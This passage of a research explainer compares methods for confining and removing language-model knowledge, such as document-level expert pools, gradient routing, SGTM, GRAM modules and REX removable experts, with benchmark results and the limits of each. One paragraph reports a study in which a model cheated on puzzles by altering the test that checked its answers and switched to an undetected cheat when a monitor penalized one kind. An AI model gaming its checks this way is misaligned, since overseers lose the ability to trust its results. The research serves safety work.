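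Their own method uses something that training text already contains, the boundaries between documents. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. So during training, all the tokens of a document have to choose their experts from one pool, while other documents can use other pools. The router picks the pool itself. If *pₜ*(*i*) is the probability that it gives expert *i* for token *t*, and the document has *T* tokens, then the pool *D* contains the *d* experts with the highest average

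(1/*T*) Σ *pₜ*(*i*)

The router then sets the probabilities of all the experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest:

*qₜ*(*i*) = *pₜ*(*i*) / Σ *pₜ*(*j*)

where the sum covers the experts in *D*. Each token goes to the *k* experts with the highest *qₜ*.

Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a post that accompanied the model's release in May, illustrates the rule with ten experts, a pool of four, and two experts per token. With invented probabilities for a document that consists only of "The wound healed", the calculation might look like this:

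| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 4 | Expert 7 | Expert 9 | Each of the other five | Ordinary choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 7 |
| wound | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |
| healed | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.03 | | |

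The pool consists of experts 1, 4, 7 and 9. Expert 2 has the highest weight for "The" but is not in the pool because its weights for the other two words are low. "The" therefore goes to experts 4 and 7, whose rescaled weights are 0.20/0.45 and 0.15/0.45, or 0.44 and 0.33. In a legal document, the same word might go to two other experts.

This probably explains much of why the method works. An ordinary model can route articles and commas to a few experts that every subject then depends on. Under the pool rule, those experts are often unavailable, so each group has to learn to handle common words itself. Each group can then work alone, though the groups duplicate some of what they learn.

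### Pool size and load balancing

If the pool has only as many experts as each token uses, every token in a document gets the same experts. If the pool includes every expert, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min first tried a fixed pool of 32 out of 127 experts, plus one more shared by every token. The model adapted too closely to that pool size, scoring 36.6 percent on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but only 33.6 percent with all of them. They therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 to 127. This raised the score to 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with all of them.

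Load balancing had to cover many documents at once. Balancing over small batches conflicted with the rule that each document use only its own pool of experts, which made training unstable. In a large batch, the documents can together use all the experts, even though each uses only its own pool. Small-batch balancing can also erase experts' subject preferences in ordinary models.

### How much can a subset do?

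The final model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on a trillion tokens and trained an ordinary mixture of experts of the same design on the same text. For each subject area in MMLU, they used 40 percent of the questions to find the experts that the router favoured, deleted the others, and tested the resulting subset on the remaining questions. They did the same with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

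The table gives EMO's scores in percent, without fine-tuning the subsets. The last column is for an ordinary model trained with the pool rule only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, rule used only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 (50%) | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
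| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO scored about 1 point lower overall with a quarter of its experts and about 3 points lower with an eighth. The matched ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so a 15-point loss would lower the ordinary model's score from 42.4 to about 27, just above guessing. EMO with an eighth of its experts kept about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing. That subset has roughly 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

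Wang, Bhagia and Min also chose experts with the method that Dong and colleagues had used to halve DeepSeek-R1. It helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but scores still fell sharply in the smaller subsets. With EMO, the selection method made little difference, and one sample question with a few worked examples was enough to find a good subset. EMO's abilities seem to be grouped before any experts are selected. The last column of the table suggests that a developer can achieve some of this grouping late in training.

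In a comparison using shorter training runs of 130 billion tokens, EMO's 32-expert subsets matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch on the same text. This is close to what the proposal to replace separate services needs, since one expensive training run supplies many small specialized models. The subsets did worse than separately trained models on MMLU's miscellaneous category, which the researchers left out of their averages because it isn't a single subject. That weakness makes sense if each subset has a limited range of abilities.

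Training EMO this way slightly lowers the whole model's scores on four of the five measures. It scored 12.0 on GSM8K against the ordinary model's 13.9, 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 63.1 against 63.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, and 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU. EMO's developers describe this as matching the ordinary model. The differences are small, but they are probably not chance, because the shorter training runs produced the same pattern on all five measures. Nobody has yet reported whether the differences grow or shrink in a model large enough to compete with current ones.

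### From prepositions to politics

To see what the experts had specialized in, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by the router's probabilities. An AI model then labeled each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included US politics and elections, health and wellness, and film and music reviews. EMO put most tokens of a health article in the health cluster, whereas the ordinary model scattered them across clusters by type of word.

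Tokens from one document use similar experts in EMO partly because its training forced them to. A more informative finding is that different documents on the same subject also use similar experts, which the training did not require. In a sample of 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 subjects, most pairs of subjects had a similarity in expert use (1 means identical proportions) above 0.6 in the ordinary model. In EMO, most pairs were below 0.4, especially in the later layers. The early layers separated subjects poorly in both models.

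Some of the grouping is still unrelated to subject. EMO has a separate cluster for the first token of every document, where the model has no context yet. From the second token onwards, it usually settles into a pattern of expert use that lasts for the rest of the document.

### Retraining a subset and putting it back

A developer can test a subset of experts alone, like any pruned model, but changing the subset and returning it to the full model is harder. Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts, then put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but not to the level the subset had reached alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the other 96 experts. The researchers call the test preliminary and give no results for other subjects, so it doesn't show whether performance on those subjects changed.

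They also suggest that operators could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. They did not test this. Their experiments measured how well a subset performed in its own subject, and a subset that does well in medicine may also answer questions about gambling. Half of DeepSeek-R1, chosen for maths, still scored 46 percent on programming.

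EMO's training also makes it easy for abilities to spread across experts. Pool sizes were drawn evenly from 8 to 127, so half of all documents could use at least 68 of the 127 experts. Many experts outside the gambling group will therefore have processed text about gambling. The attention blocks and the shared expert, which are included in every subset, processed all of it.

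## Can a capability be confined to one part and switched off?

A developer who wants to remove a subject later needs to control every part of the model that learns from it, including the parts that EMO's experts share. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to do this.

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each one would affect the model's error on a piece of text. In its simplest form, gradient routing first multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

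new parameters = old parameters − *η* · *m*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient for text *x*, *m*(*x*) is the mask, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. A parameter with a mask of 1 learns as usual. A parameter with a mask of 0 still helps to predict the text but doesn't change. So if the mask for virology papers is 0 everywhere except in a few reserved neurons, only those neurons can learn from the papers, and the developer can delete the neurons afterwards.

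Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They checked the division by training a separate network to redraw all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could draw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time. Training a network on only half of the digits without routing didn't produce this separation, because its 32 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other half.

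The researchers use an approach known as selective modularity. They impose a division in the network only where safety depends on one and let training arrange the rest, without trying to explain the whole network.

### Absorption

Gradient routing needs labels, and a developer who has them could instead use data filtering, which leaves the labelled text out of training. But filtering removes only the labelled text, so the whole network still learns from any unlabelled text on the subject.

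Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of this ability than filtering did. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

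The researchers call the advantage with missing labels absorption, and propose that it works in three steps:

1. The labelled text makes the reserved neurons develop features that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the subject, so it makes smaller errors there.
3. Smaller errors leave the rest of the network with less to learn.

For example, training corrects the score of the right next word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the reserved neurons raise *p* from 0.05 to 0.90, then 1 − *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the correction shrinks by the same factor.

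Absorption requires the reserved part to be active when the model trains on the unlabelled text. In a DEMix model, an unlabelled forest story goes only to the general expert, which learns all of it. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the forest expert from such a model removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

Absorption can also spread further than a developer wants. In another model, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. The words most closely associated with that number later included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed them. This spread would help a developer who wanted to use a few examples to remove American geography, but not one who wanted to remove California and keep Oregon.

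The early method also damaged the model's general ability. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words common in virology and then deleted the reserved neurons. Perplexity rose more than fivefold on biology papers and about sevenfold on ordinary web text. The loss was concentrated in biology only after repair. Following some training on web text and brief retraining on two biology papers, perplexity was still about 20 percent higher on biology but only 3 percent higher on web text.

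### SGTM: one removable subject

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In every layer, they reserve some neurons and one attention head. (An attention block has several heads, which work side by side and move different information.) Training then depends on the label:

| Training text | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that learn |
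|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, so there is less disruption when the developer sets them to zero after training. The third row allows absorption.

Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article only one label, so biology in articles on medicine or history went unlabelled. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on general subjects,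 the SGTM model did worse on biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model. SGTM needed about 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

The researchers then tried to teach biology back to each model and counted how much biology text it took to match a model trained on everything:

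| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a standard method that trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states when it processes text about the unwanted subject. The full model had originally learned biology from about 137 million tokens, so undoing SGTM took about two-thirds as much text as the original learning, while undoing RMU took about a tenth. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from its being a slightly weaker model overall. The researchers compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered one whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance, and the later stages of relearning looked alike in both.

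They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish, removed Spanish, and calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7 percent. With filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging. But Spanish has its own vocabulary and is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from medicine.

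The Spanish experiment only partly supports the absorption explanation. With all the masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, as expected. But Spanish text changed the other parameters almost as much as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

### GRAM: a permanent core and several modules

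An SGTM model has one removable part, so it comes in two versions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted many versions, so that a vetted virology laboratory could use one that knows virology while everyone else used one that doesn't. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has an ordinary feed-forward block, the core, and a much smaller module for each sensitive subject. For a hidden state *x*, the layer computes

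output = Core(*x*) + Σ *mᵢEᵢ*(*x*)

where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of module *i* and *mᵢ* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router. The operator sets the switches for a whole deployment, and they stay the same for every token.

In training, general text always changes the core. In the more realistic experiments, a random module is also on a fifth of the time, so that the core learns to work with the modules. For text on a sensitive subject, the core and the matching module are both on. The module always learns from this text, and the core learns from it half the time. GRAM therefore can't guarantee, as FlexOlmo does, that nothing outside the deleted part learned from the data.

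### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well. They call this the compute ratio:

ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same error) / (training steps it needs to reach its own final error)

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and after 60,000 it predicts virology papers as well as a GRAM model with its virology module off. The GRAM model's ratio is then 0.6. Models improve slowly late in training, so this ratio doesn't mean that the GRAM model has lost 40 percent of its knowledge. If error is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, it is only about 5 percent higher at 60,000 steps than at 100,000. Much of predicting a virology paper is also predicting ordinary English, which the core can still do.

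In their first test, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which could be removed. The table gives average compute ratios, and the last column is for the removed topics after brief fine-tuning on them.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
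| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was almost as good as training a separate model for each combination of topics. DEMix did badly because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from the few stories on its own topic.

The difference shows in how the models continued a story about a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. With the module for aliens on, the GRAM model described a small alien in his yard, and with it off, the model described the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields. A model trained without the alien stories also wrote about a robot.

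The results depended heavily on how often the core learned from the removable topics. When it never did, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics, but only 0.88 for kept topics, those with their module on. When it always did, the ratio rose to 0.89 for removed topics and 1.04 for kept ones. Brief fine-tuning then brought the removed topics back to 0.97, so hardly anything had been confined to the modules.

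The researchers next trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. GRAM again came close to matching separate filtered models. Training a model on general text only and then adding a low-rank adapter for each subject worked about as well. Both methods also resisted fine-tuning, though the imagined attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker could partly recover a subject even from a filtered model.

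### Why four modules give sixteen models

Each module is either on or off, so four modules give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

capability profiles, meaning combinations of subjects that a version of the model knows. One profile has no modules on, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. A developer who used filtering would need a separate training run for each, or 16 runs. With ten modules there would be 1,024 profiles, still from one run.

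This only helps if the modules work together. The main experiments covered the five profiles with at most one module on. In a further test, Roland and colleagues switched on all four, and the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with only the virology module on. This was surprising because the model had never been trained with all four on at once. When they combined four adapters in the same way, performance generally got worse.

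*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge much more finely. It gives each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own pseudo-random selection of neurons from a shared pool, so an operator can switch off one source without changing any parameters.

### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training text. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general. GRAM trained on it with the core and all the modules switched on, which lets the relevant module learn from the text without a label. In models with 400 million parameters, the removed subjects had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

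The researchers attribute this to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller than in their other experiments to get good results. They hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. Such a classifier might catch research papers on a subject but miss the same information in old forum posts. A module that has learned only from papers may absorb less of what the posts contain. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

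They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models also improve as they grow. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. This matters for safety because what someone can do with a model depends on its absolute ability. The two largest sizes had only one run each, so their results are less certain.

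### REX: changing a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both have to be in place when a model first learns a subject, so they are no help with existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a method for finished mixtures of experts called REX, short for relocating into removable experts. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested it on three open models:

1. They counted how often the router chose each expert for text on the sensitive subject and for general text. An expert chosen for 20 percent of sensitive tokens and 4 percent of general ones is a better candidate than one chosen for 60 and 58 percent, because the second is useful for everything.
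2. In each layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest differences and added the copies as removable experts. They also scaled down the originals, by half in some models, to weaken what those knew.
3. They trained the model further. Only the removable experts could learn from sensitive text and only the original experts from general text, while the router learned from both. Extra penalties trained the router to send sensitive tokens to the removable experts and keep other tokens away from them.
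4. They deleted the removable experts and applied a light version of RMU to some of the experts that remained.

In some runs, including the biology run on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the researchers kept the copied experts fixed during the third step. So they copied knowledge into the new experts and let it fade from the old ones, rather than moving it.

The researchers tested the result with multiple-choice questions related to biological hazards, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The Qwen model scored 80.8 percent with its removable experts and 32.4 percent without them. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 80.1 to 77.2 percent. A company could therefore keep the full model for authorized researchers and release the reduced one to the public.

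### What removal leaves behind

The drop from 80.8 to 32.4 percent seems to show that nearly all the biology was in the removable experts. But both of these scores come from after the unlearning step. Scores from before it show how much removal achieved by itself:

| Model | With the removable experts | Without them | Without them, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 81.8% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
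| Intern-S2 | 79.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 76.2% | 70.2% | 33.6% |

Removal alone left the Qwen model with about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and Intern-S2 with nearly three-quarters. The removable experts mattered, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 left its score at 78.9 percent. But much of the knowledge was elsewhere, including in the attention blocks and shared experts, which REX doesn't change during relocation.

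The researchers conclude that the knowledge is in the removable experts, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model restores its score to 80.8 percent. But the removable experts may be restoring access to knowledge stored elsewhere, by letting biology tokens bypass the ordinary experts whose output RMU scrambles.

Further training is a harder test, because people often fine-tune open models after release. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the Qwen model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with life-science material left out:

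| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, with the removable experts put back for fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the removable experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |

REX lasted much better than RMU, the best-known of the nine unlearning methods in the comparison. But only a developer who still has the removable experts can get the 42.8 percent result, because while those experts are in place, they absorb most of what fine-tuning would otherwise teach the rest of the model about biology. Anyone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so 63.0 percent is the better guide to what happens after release. Someone who deliberately trained the public version on biology would probably recover more.

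REX also lowers scores in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the three models' scores. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent after unlearning with REX and 85.8 percent after the same unlearning without it. On all other subjects, it scored 83.2 percent with REX and 84.2 percent without it. A hospital using the public version would lose some of the medical knowledge it wanted.

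### Entangled capabilities

Cloud and colleagues call capabilities entangled when they depend on some of the same knowledge or skills. For example, much of what a person would need to misuse biology is part of ordinary biology. Removing only the most dangerous documents from the training data may not help, because a model could learn enough from the rest to assist misuse. Removing all related documents would make the model useless to biologists.

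Entangled capabilities can sometimes be separated. Suppose a dangerous task takes ten pieces of knowledge and medicine uses eight of them. Removing the other two would prevent the task and leave medicine intact. If medicine uses all ten, no training method can remove the danger without harming medicine. Cloud and colleagues claim only that gradient routing may achieve a better trade-off than filtering, not that it avoids the trade-off. Anthropic, which supported the GRAM research, likewise warns in its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

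Nobody knows whether GRAM works at the scale of leading models. Anthropic hasn't applied it to any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues tested it only on pretrained models, and they don't know whether training a model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation. The REX results suggest this could depend on whether the removable parts are present during that training. Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of how much the models could help someone carry out a task.

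Gradient routing can work in later training when the target is a type of behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model on number puzzles in which it could cheat by changing the test that checked its answer. A monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. When they penalized that kind, the model learned another and used it about 26 percent of the time. When they instead let the detected cases change only a removable part of the model and then deleted that part, the model almost never engaged in cheating of any kind. This result is only weak evidence about removing knowledge that is already spread through a network.

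### Could a model work out what is missing?

A reader of an online version of the GRAM post asked whether the method would still be useful once models could keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge themselves. In the example of ten pieces of knowledge, a good enough reasoner might deduce the last two from the other eight, or a user might paste them into the prompt. A reply in the discussion of Roland and colleagues' post pointed out that filtering has the same problem, but argued that removal still helps. A model that has to read a lot of virology before it can answer needs much more computation, and the developer can watch for such material and intervene.

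That seems right for models available only through a company's own service. If the parameters are public, nobody is monitoring the prompts, and the only remaining obstacles are the cost and difficulty of supplying the missing knowledge. Both should shrink as models get better at reasoning. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, and they recommend using SGTM alongside other safeguards. Drexler's argument for limiting what a component knows has the same weakness, because a more capable system can infer more.
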